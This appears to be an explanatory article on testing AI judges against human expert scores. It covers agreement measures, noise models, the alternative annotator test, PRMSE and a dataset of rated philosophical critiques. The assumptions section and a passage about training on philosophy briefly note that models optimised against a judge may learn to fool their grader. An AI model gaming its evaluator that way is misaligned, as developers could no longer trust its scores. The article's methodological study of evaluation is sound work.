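# Distance to human expert scores as a test of AI judges, and its weaknesses

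## How an AI judge is tested against expert scores

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to score or label a piece of work or to choose between pieces. The work may be a student's essay, a philosophical argument, a research proposal or another model's answer. Researchers also call an AI judge an "automated evaluator", "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

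*LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the usual reason for using an AI judge: human grading is expensive and slow, and the volume of model evaluations keeps growing. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, adds consistency as a reason, since one automatic grader can treat many models alike. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, switched from grading its editing agent by hand to using LLM graders that people recalibrate from time to time.

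When a task has an answer key, anyone can check an AI judge by counting its correct verdicts. Essays and arguments have no answer key, so developers usually compare the judge's scores with those of subject experts. AI judges need this check because they have known biases. UK AISI lists a tendency to favour outputs from models of the same family, longer outputs, and outputs with certain styles or keywords.

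### The steps of the test

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to work through because it covers philosophy and related fields, where answer keys are scarcest.

The dataset holds 951 rated critiques on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Each item pairs a short text that argues for a position with a critique of it. A rubric defines what each score means on seven scales from 0 to 1, including how central the attacked point is to the position, how strongly the critique attacks it, how correct and how clear the critique is, and how good it is overall. Experts then scored the critiques by hand without being shown the source. A short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to score.

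The researchers then set the reference score, the number or label that the judge has to match. Some teams average several experts' scores, and others take a majority vote. Cooper and colleagues mostly used the ratings of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the critiques. The judge then scores the same texts on the same scales, and the researchers compute the distance between its scores and the reference scores.

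In one item, the position text is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a poor objection because the premise only reports a belief, and Cooper scored it 0 overall, 0 for strength and 0 for correctness. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9, 0.9 and 1. The two agreed on the other scales, and both gave 1 for centrality. The team's loss gives a weight of 0.5 to the overall score, 0.2 to centrality multiplied by strength, 0.1 to correctness, and the rest to the remaining scales. The model's loss on this item is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Its average loss over 933 items was 0.242. GPT-5 had the lowest average of the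 29 models in that comparison, at 0.211.

### The formal statement

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the validation set, the items that both experts and judge have scored. Write $e_{ij}$ for the score that expert $j$ gives item $i$, and let $a$ be the rule that combines $m$ expert scores into a reference score:

$$r_i = a(e_{i1}, \dots, e_{im})$$

If $J(x_i)$ is the judge's score and $\ell$ is a loss, meaning a number that grows as two scores move apart, then the judge's distance is the average loss:

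$$D(J) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(J(x_i),\, r_i\big)$$

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) express the same test as the expected agreement, rather than distance, between judge and humans on a randomly drawn item. They also separate three choices implicit in the formula: how to ask the experts for ratings, how to combine the answers, and which measure to apply.

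The measures in use fall into a few families.

| Family | What it compares | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | Size of the gap between two scores | Mean absolute error, mean squared error |
| Categorical agreement | Whether two labels match | Exact match, kappa, precision and recall |
| Order and correlation | Whether items rise and fall together | Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, pairwise ranking error |
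| Distributional | How experts' votes spread over the options, against the judge's probabilities | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
| Multi-label | Which options each side finds acceptable | Coverage, squared error on each option |

Order-based measures need a small change to the formula. Pairwise ranking error is an average over pairs of items: the share of pairs that the judge puts in the opposite order from the expert. A correlation is calculated from the whole set of items. The choice of which family of measures to use can change which judge performs best.

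### Kappa, reliability and validity

Exact match is the simplest measure and can badly mislead. Suppose 90% of answers deserve a pass. A judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and has never caught a bad answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random while keeping their overall proportions of pass and fail. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the judge that passes everything, $p_o$ is 0.9 and $p_e$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0.

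In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared exact match with kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Exact match exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably does not explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The 85% figure excludes items that humans called a tie, which may explain some of the rest.

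Two older ideas from the social sciences, reliability and validity, help explain what a good kappa would establish. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent scores of the same item agree. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to lower reliability and systematic error, or bias, to lower validity. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid.

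An AI judge can be consistent and still judge badly. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always prefers the answer shown first would repeat its verdicts perfectly. They found two milder real cases, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, yet with Qwen the answer in one position won about 69% of the time, even though every pair was run in both orders. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human rights cases, reports a related pattern. Its three AI judges ranked the tested systems in the same order, but on individual cases even the best judge had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the average of three human annotators.

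Closeness to expert scores is used as evidence that an AI judge is valid. Measurement theorists call this convergent evidence, meaning that a new measure gains credit by agreeing with one that is already valid. The inference therefore requires the expert scores to be valid. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human judgments behind many language benchmarks may lack validity, since the instructions to annotators were often vague or missing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) says that researchers almost universally assume that agreement with a validated label set shows validity, and reports that a family of judges blind to the quality in question could still reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets.

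### Three uses of the distance

To choose a judge, a developer measures how far each candidate model or prompt is from the expert scores and keeps the one with the smallest distance. This only requires ranking the candidates, so the developer doesn't need to know what distance would count as good. Researchers also report the distance as a benchmark result. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, uses its models to rate the philosophical critiques and reports their mean loss over 747 critiques, with a confidence interval.

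Certifying that an AI judge may replace people is a yes-or-no decision, so it needs a pass mark. A common one is the level of agreement among the experts themselves. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pass mark in a typical way. Its benchmark asks models to propose scientific formulas, and AI judges decide whether a formula is scientifically valid, whether it recovers a hidden law, and whether the model has merely recited a published one. For each of these scores, five researchers relabelled 135 items without seeing the judge's label or the model's name, and the team used the majority vote as the reference score.

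| Score | Judge against majority (kappa) | Expert against expert (range of kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Hidden law | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

All three judges fell within the human range, though the validity judge only barely did, and Huang and colleagues took this as support for using them on the whole benchmark. The comparison slightly favors the judges, because the majority score of five experts is a steadier target than one colleague's score. Against single experts, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88.

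Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the same idea into a statistical test, the alt-test. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The procedure sets aside each annotator in turn and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. It then tests whether the judge does at least as well as the annotator, within an allowance $\varepsilon$ made because the judge is cheaper. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues advise against ranking judges by number of wins, which can take only four values with three annotators. They instead use the judge's average probability of matching or beating an annotator.

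*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses the alt-test at its usual scale, with three graduate students, 50 items per task and an allowance of 0.15. One judge won against two of the three students and another won against all three, and the paper concludes that both can reliably stand in for human annotators. But with that allowance, a judge can pass even if its scores are somewhat further from the group's than those of the student it replaces.

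The distance to expert scores can also be used to train a judge, by having an algorithm reduce it. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method for training judges that compare two answers is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. *RoboJudge* (2026) applies the same all-or-nothing reward to numerical scores of generated video, so if the reference is 5, scores of 4 and 1 both receive a reward of 0. Earlier work trained judges on squared error, which penalizes near misses less than large errors, and *REAL* (2026) extends this approach to reinforcement learning.

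### A recipe for developers

Product teams often mix these uses. Google's guide *Build an expert judge*, from Chrome for Developers, uses the example of an app that writes a motto and picks a colour palette for a company. Three brand designers agree on a rubric, label 30 to 50 samples PASS or FAIL, and write down their reasons. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.61, they rewrite the rubric and try again. The majority label becomes the reference score. The developer puts the rubric and a few labelled examples into the judge's prompt and measures precision (how often a FAIL from the judge is right) and recall (how many of the experts' FAILs it catches). For toxic mottos the target is 100% recall, even if that means false alarms. The developer revises the prompt until the judge meets its targets, then runs a final test on 15 to 20 new samples.

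The final exam is the right idea, but it has only twenty samples. If one motto in ten is a FAIL, about two of the twenty will be FAILs. With two FAILs, recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Revising a judge's prompt to match human scores is a form of manual training, and it can take many rounds. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes about 50 revisions of one judge prompt, made with the help of an AI agent, which raised kappa against human reviews from 0.37 to 0.55. Kappa for the same prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, so the team tested changes one at a time and did not pursue small gains. They also rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason, an error that measuring the distance to human scores cannot detect.

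### What the test assumes

A small distance is good evidence of a good judge if five things hold.

1. **Each item has a right score.** Guerdan and colleagues dispute this for properties such as toxicity, where one rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, depending on how they read the instructions.
2. **Experts see the right score apart from random error.** If they lean in one direction, a judge that leans with them has a smaller distance than a judge that is correct.
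3. **The experts' errors are independent,** of one another and of the judge's. Only then does averaging cancel them. A time-saving tip from Chrome for Developers puts this at risk: an LLM drafts the labels and experts correct them, so any mistake that the experts miss goes into the reference score.
4. **The validation set resembles later use.** In the philosophy dataset, long critiques by the research team are almost always strong and model-written ones are disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could score well by picking up on such differences, which would be little help on texts from elsewhere.
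5. **Nobody optimises against the judge.** The distance describes work whose authors were not trying to please this particular judge. Developers also use judges' scores to train other models, and that training favours whatever the judge scores highly, its mistakes included.

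## The case for expert scores as the target

The problem of grading work without an answer key is much older than language models. In the 1960s Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, wrote a program to score school essays. Computers of the time could not follow an argument, so the program counted things like words and commas as indirect signs of quality. Page weighted the counts so that the total came as close as possible to the average grade from a panel of human judges. He argued that if a program agrees with the judges about as well as they agree with one another, it can do a judge's work.

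In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and F. Jay Breyer proposed a set of pass marks based on this idea. A program's scores should reach a correlation and a weighted kappa of at least 0.70 with human scores. (Weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones.) At a correlation of 0.70, the program accounts for about half the variance in the human scores (0.7² = 0.49). Agreement between human and machine also had to be within 0.10 of the agreement between two humans. They also wanted evidence that the scores track other measures of ability and are fair to different groups of test-takers.

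Machine translation researchers similarly score translations with automatic metrics and choose between metrics by how well each one matches human ratings. The field's annual WMT competition ranks metrics this way. Markus Freitag and colleagues (2021) found a reason to pay for expert ratings. Professional translators ranked the competing translation systems quite differently from crowd workers, and some automatic metrics matched the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

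Most readers roughly agree on what a good translation has to do. Philosophy is a harder case because experts disagree about the answers themselves.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

The Aunt Dahlia example comes from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of philosophical critiques that researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built with Anthropic. The dataset is designed for conceptual questions, which Cooper and colleagues define as questions with no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a fast algorithm for factoring integers exists is not, because a proof would settle it. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, mathematicians can prove that a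 set of axioms is inconsistent, but not which axioms a fair voting system ought to satisfy.

An AI judge of conclusions would need to know whether utilitarianism is true, and nobody can supply that label. Cooper and colleagues hold that people can rate arguments with much less dispute, especially when they can see the surrounding debate. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for welfare. Bob could object that our intuitions about trolley cases depend on more than consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when utilities are infinite. Alice and Bob may never agree about utilitarianism, but they can agree that both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't already answered them. They can also agree that the trolley objection is more central, though it will always depend on intuition, and that the infinity objection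 is easier to make watertight but becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice restricts the theory to finite cases.

Cooper and colleagues say that this claim is hard to justify theoretically, so they offer observations instead. Few of the big philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often accept that the same arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. In the team's own rating sessions, people who disagreed about a critique's conclusion could still agree on how strong the critique was. This is decent evidence that experts can agree about arguments, but weaker evidence that they are right, because people who learned philosophy from the same books may share the same blind spots.

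The last step in the case is that arguments experts rate highly help people reach better conclusions. The fact that people typically form their philosophical views by weighing arguments supports this only weakly. AI debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AIs argue opposite sides to help a human judge better, relies on a related assumption. Researchers have tested debate on questions with known answers, where they can count how often the human ends up right, but they can't run that test on philosophical questions because the answers aren't known.

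Expert ratings also have a practical use in training models. A commenter on *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post that is sceptical of this kind of work, compares philosophy with mathematics. In mathematics, a developer can generate a huge number of attempts and use an automatic check to find the rare one with a clever new idea. Without such a check, as in philosophy, the developer is much more likely to reward noise or teach the model to fool its grader. Expert ratings supply a little of the missing signal.

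### Positions, critiques and the rubric

A position in LMCA ranges from one line to an essay of many pages. In the version with 951 critiques, the team adapted 168 positions from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Others came from volunteers' philosophy coursework and existing debate datasets. The team also wrote some itself and had models write most of another 68. Each critique is meant to refute its position as fully as possible, and the expert scores it on the rubric's seven dimensions.

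| Dimension | What the expert estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own claims are true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
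| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The rubric defines centrality and strength in terms of probability. For example, someone might argue that either X or Y would establish Z, and treat X and Y as independent, each with a 50% chance of being true. Z then has a probability of 75%. If X turns out to be false, the probability of Z falls to 50%, which is a third lower, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. Centrality times strength is the share of the position that the critique refutes. The researchers use only this product when they compare scores, because experts often can't say whether a critique is a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one.

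Experts start from the same product when they choose the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A complete refutation in a muddled, error-filled text might get only 0.5.

Many of the rubric's rules keep the rater's own opinions out of the scores. A critique that only reports that most philosophers reject a view gets a strength of 0. Bare disagreement also scores low. Raters who already know an objection must score it as if they were seeing it for the first time. When a position is ambiguous, they mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

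These rules make the ratings easier to reproduce, but some are conventions that another team could reasonably change. For example, LMCA gives no weight to what most specialists think, although that is some evidence about a hard question. A judge whose scores are close to these experts' scores has therefore learned both to recognise good arguments and to apply the experts' rubric.

The team also chose critiques that would be hard for AI judges. It had models write many critiques, ran its best AI judges on all of them, and added those on which the judges disagreed most. It also added critiques that these judges had rated highly, some of them wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. Models wrote about half of the 951 critiques.

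This selection uses expert time on the critiques that best distinguish between judges. But it also makes LMCA unrepresentative of ordinary critiques, and a judge's scores would probably be closer to the experts' on a random batch. The selection may also be slightly unfair to the judges the team used to find difficult items. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes the selection pressure as fairly weak for its own model, which was trained on LMCA ratings, because nobody chose critiques specifically to fool that model.

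### Two critiques of Aunt Dahlia

The weak critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", since it says she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Cooper gave the critique an overall score of 0. Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen, both members of the team, gave it 0 and 0.05. All three gave it full marks for centrality, because the argument would fail if a premise contained a hidden moral claim. The critique fails on strength, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes.

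Another critique in LMCA attacks the same argument's premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. For the argument to work, this premise has to imply that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument has an "ought" among its premises after all. The three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 scored the weak critique 0.9, although its written reasoning came close to the right answer. The reasoning included the point that the premise grammatically describes a belief, but concluded that the content of the belief implicitly introduced a moral claim anyway and that the critique was excellent. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong verdict after little reasoning. Adding rated examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly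 and prevented some of these errors.

This pair is an unusually favorable example for expert scores. Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought", and both are short and clear, so a judge that looked only at the conclusion or the prose could not tell which was better. The experts could, without having to settle whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is". But the mistake here is logical, so anyone can check it once someone points it out, whereas many philosophical critiques rest on intuition.

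### The 2025 results and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared about 40 models by pairwise ranking error, with larger mistakes counting for more. Random scores gave an error of 0.173. GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080, GPT-4o had 0.146, and the small GPT-4.1 nano was no better than chance.

Models with greater general ability mostly ranked higher as judges. The team had considered that stronger models might be worse judges, since companies also train them to please users and perhaps not to question accepted ideas. The result counts in favour of the ratings, because if Cooper's scores were largely personal taste, it would be odd for models to get closer to them as they improved at other tasks.

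Reasoning modes, which have a model work through a problem at length before answering, made little difference in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 had an error of 0.090 without its reasoning mode and 0.086 with it. Cooper and colleagues guessed that companies had trained these modes mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit didn't carry over to philosophy.

These results are now out of date. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an error of 0.050 for the later Claude Opus 4.8 in a small test. LMCA has also grown by about half. The August 2026 release, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), has 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. LMCA is now the largest part of that index, which has three benchmarks.

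| Benchmark | Weight | What it measures | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Closeness to expert ratings of arguments | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Logical consistency of a model's stated beliefs and preferences | 100 |
| DTBench capabilities | 20% | Correct answers to 407 questions on decision theory | About 100 |

Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the LMCA results, describes the LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The ceiling is 85 because the ratings contain noise that even an ideal judge could not predict.

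ACCoRD doesn't need experts to score the model's answers. In one kind of item, a model gives the probability of A, and another copy of the same model gives the probability of A and B together. If the model is consistent, the second number can't be higher than the first. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved by hand.

DTBench does have an answer key for its multiple-choice questions, which cover situations where an agent faces an accurate prediction of its behaviour or deals with near copies of itself. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the questions, and Cooper independently validated all of them.

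The weights put the ceiling for the whole index at 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Models had little room left to improve on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected the same to start happening with LMCA about a year later.

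40% of the index doesn't depend on matching anyone's ratings of arguments. That seems wise, because a model can imitate expert ratings well and still contradict itself. Its answers can also be perfectly consistent but bad, which is presumably why consistency has a much smaller weight than LMCA.

### One person's ratings

An obvious objection is that LMCA measures agreement with Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. The official score averages all available experts' ratings, but there are only 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 arguments can have more than one. At least 782 arguments, over half, have a single rating, which is nearly always Cooper's.

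This matters for items such as one about poverty and freedom. The position is that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call one free to walk and the other unfree. Cooper, the main rater, gave the critique 0.35 overall. Alexander Kastner and Nguyen gave it 0.70, and Oesterheld gave it 0.78. Discussion didn't close the gap, because the scores depended on how compelling each rater found the example. An AI judge that answered 0.70 would match Kastner and Nguyen exactly but differ from Cooper by 0.35.

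The team replies mainly that it checked Cooper's scores. Its first release post, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, describes how five other people rated some of the same critiques. Raters worked without seeing one another's first scores, then discussed the large disagreements, and the dataset keeps the scores from before and after discussion. On about 200 shared critiques, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Cooper and colleagues think that rating arguments substantially reduces subjectivity, but they accept that other raters might have produced different results.

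In practice this shows that Cooper's ratings are not eccentric by the standards of the group.

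## Expert scores as noisy measurements

One critique in LMCA attacks the claim that approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, frees voters from thinking about strategy. In the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, four experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. A statistician would treat these as noisy measurements, each a little above or below the critique's true score, which is probably close to their mean of about 0.32.

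If expert scores are noisy measurements, a judge that differs from one expert by 0.05 may have made no mistake. People who take this view, many of them in educational testing, still use expert scores as the target, but they want researchers to measure the noise in those scores and allow for it before drawing conclusions about a judge.

### The true-score model

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century, writes each expert score as a true score plus an error:

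$$e_{ij} = t_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The errors average zero and don't depend on the true score, the other experts' errors or the judge's errors. Here the true score $t_i$ is the average score that item $i$ would get from infinitely many similar experts, so it includes any bias they all share.

Now take a judge's score $J$ for an item and expand its squared distance to one expert:

$$(J - e)^2 = (J - t)^2 - 2(J - t)\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$$

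The middle term averages zero, because the expert's error has nothing to do with how far the judge is from the truth. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the expert's errors, this leaves

$$E[(J - e)^2] = E[(J - t)^2] + \sigma^2$$

Noise in an expert's scores adds the same amount, on average, to every judge's squared distance from that expert. With enough items, the best judge still has the smallest distance, so noise matters little when a developer only wants to choose between judges. It matters more when a judge must come within a fixed distance of the expert to pass. If the expert's error variance is 0.02, even a perfect judge has an average squared distance of 0.02, which is a typical gap of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

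Researchers can estimate the error variance $\sigma^2$ without knowing any true scores. When two experts score the same item, the true score cancels out of the difference between their scores, and the squared difference averages $2\sigma^2$. Using the mean of $m$ experts' scores as the reference score cuts the error variance to $\sigma^2/m$.

The loss splits into the judge's error plus the noise in expert scores only when distances are squared. One of LMCA's losses uses absolute distances. With these, noise adds most to the loss of judges that are close to the truth, so good and bad judges look more alike than they are.

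### Beating the experts' own agreement

Suppose that true scores have a variance of 0.06 across items and expert errors have a variance of 0.02. Each expert's scores then have a variance of 0.08. Two experts have only the true score in common, so their correlation is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. A perfect judge has no noise of its own, and its correlation with one expert is higher:

$$\frac{0.06}{\sqrt{0.06}\,\sqrt{0.08}} = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$$

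Averaging four experts reduces the error variance to 0.005, and the perfect judge's correlation with that average is √(0.06/0.065), or about 0.96.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.75 |
| One expert with the mean of four others | 0.83 |
| Perfect judge with one expert | 0.87 |
| Perfect judge with the mean of four | 0.96 |

A judge can therefore agree with experts more than they agree with each other without being superhuman. An AI judge with exactly as much random error as one expert would have a correlation of 0.83 with the mean of four experts. A developer who compares this with the correlation of 0.75 between individual experts might wrongly announce that the judge has overtaken them. Even a judge with an error variance of 0.038, nearly twice an expert's, would reach 0.75 against the mean of four.

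To compare an AI judge with a human expert fairly, a study should measure both against the same target. If it measures the judge's distance from the mean score of four experts, it should also measure a fifth expert's distance from that mean.

### Ceilings

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses this reasoning to derive two ceilings for essay-scoring programs. Let $\rho_1$ be the reliability of one rater, defined as the share of the variance in that rater's scores that comes from true scores. Let $\rho_Y$ be the same share for the reference score, which in Uto's data is the mean or sum of two raters' scores. The theoretical ceiling, for a program that predicts every true score exactly, is $\sqrt{\rho_Y}$. The human-like ceiling, for a program whose scores are as noisy as one rater's, is $\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_Y}$.

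These ceilings apply to correlation. Uto shows that they also closely approximate the ceilings for quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure in essay scoring, which penalizes disagreements by the square of the gap between scores. This requires the program's scores to have the same mean and spread as the reference scores. In a simulation with fairly noisy raters, a program with access to the true scores had a kappa of 0.89, close to the formula's ceiling of 0.90. The two raters' kappa with each other was only 0.68.

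Uto then estimated the ceilings for two public collections of essays. ASAP has eight essay tasks, and in ELLIPSE raters scored English learners on six traits such as grammar and cohesion. Uto compared the ceilings with the results of a scorer built on the older language model BERT and with the published results of a stronger system for each collection. The stronger systems used slightly different set-ups, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

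| Average quadratic weighted kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with the other | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| BERT scorer | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Stronger system | 0.82 | 0.69 |

On ELLIPSE, a developer who aimed to match the raters' agreement would stop at 0.50, although the ceiling is 0.82. The stronger system beats the human-like ceiling there, so it predicts the raters' average better than another rater would, but it still has a lot of room to improve.

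The ceilings assume that raters' errors are independent and of similar size. If raters share a bias, they look more reliable than they are, and Uto accepts that the real ceiling may then be lower than the estimate. The errors are probably not of similar size across philosophy critiques. The four scores for the approval voting critique have a variance of about 0.002, while those for the critique about poverty and freedom, which ran from 0.35 to 0.78, have a variance of about 0.037, roughly twenty times as large. LMCA's estimated ceiling of 85 would mean that about 72% of the variance in its reference scores is signal (0.85² = 0.72), but that figure is an average over critiques on which raters disagree by very different amounts.

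### PRMSE

A ceiling shows how well a perfect judge could do on noisy scores. A related method removes the noise from the judge's result. Anastassia Loukina, Nitin Madnani, Aoife Cahill and colleagues (2020), who worked on automated essay scoring, recommended a measure with the cumbersome name of proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. It is the share of the variance in true scores that the judge accounts for:

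$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(J - t)^2]}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Nobody observes $t$, but both parts of the fraction can be calculated under the true-score model. The numerator is the judge's squared distance to an expert, minus $\sigma^2$, and the denominator is the variance of the expert's scores, minus $\sigma^2$.

Suppose a judge's squared distance to one expert is 0.035, and the variances are the same as before. Its squared distance to the truth is 0.035 − 0.02 = 0.015, so its PRMSE is 1 − 0.015/0.06 = 0.75. The PRMSE of a single expert is 1 − 0.02/0.06 = 0.67. This judge therefore tracks the true scores better than a single expert does.

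Suppose another team tests the same judge on the same essays with careless experts, whose error variance is 0.06. The judge's squared distance rises from 0.035 to 0.075 and its correlation with the experts falls, but its PRMSE is still 0.75. Loukina and colleagues favored PRMSE mainly for this stability. They showed that the usual agreement measures depend heavily on the quality of the human ratings, which makes it impossible to use those measures to compare results from teams whose raters differ in quality.

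*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), a study of AI graders for schools, reports PRMSE alongside weighted kappa because kappa counts any difference from the human score as the machine's error. The study uses the PRMSE of a second human rater as the standard to reach. PRMSE also has uses outside grading. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) gives the example of a test whose answers predict half the variance in a hidden trait, for a PRMSE of 0.50. When a score is the best possible prediction from the answers, as in that example, PRMSE equals the squared correlation between the score and the trait's true value.

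PRMSE needs many items that two or more independent experts have scored. With few such items, the estimate of $\sigma^2$ is noisy, and subtracting it can produce absurd results, such as a PRMSE above 1. The method also cannot correct for errors that the experts share, because it counts them as part of the true score.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' alt-test avoids estimating true scores. It leaves out one annotator and compares both the judge and that annotator with the same group of remaining annotators, so noise in the group's scores affects both comparisons.

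Suppose three annotators give an item 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the judge gives it 0.7. The procedure first leaves out the annotator who gave 0.8, then measures how far the judge and that annotator each are from the remaining scores, 0.6 and 0.7, using root mean squared distance. The judge's distance is 0.07 and the annotator's is 0.16, so the judge wins the item. The judge also wins when the procedure leaves out the annotator who gave 0.6. It ties with the annotator who gave 0.7, and a tie counts in favour of both. For labels such as PASS and FAIL, the procedure uses the share of matching labels instead of the distance.

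Over all items, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share on which the judge does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the annotator if a t-test supports

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

at the usual 5% level, after a correction for running several tests at once. The share of annotators whom the judge beats is its winning rate.

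Calderon and colleagues suggest setting the allowance $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. When they varied the allowance for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed above 0.3 and nearly all failed below 0.05.

The result also depends on the number of items. Suppose the judge does at least as well as an expert on 60% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 70%. The judge is 10 points behind, within the allowance of 20. With 100 items the t-statistic is about −1.2, too weak to count as a win. With 300 items and the same percentages it is about −2.1, and the judge wins, because the larger sample is stronger evidence that the judge is worse than the expert by less than the allowance.

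With a plain prompt, none of the six models in the study passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of expert ratings of summaries. When better prompts were included, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. SummEval's annotators gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source text. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and passed on that aspect, while stronger models failed. Its overall correlation with the annotators on SummEval was 0.12. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each aspect separately and giving rare scores more weight when one score dominates.

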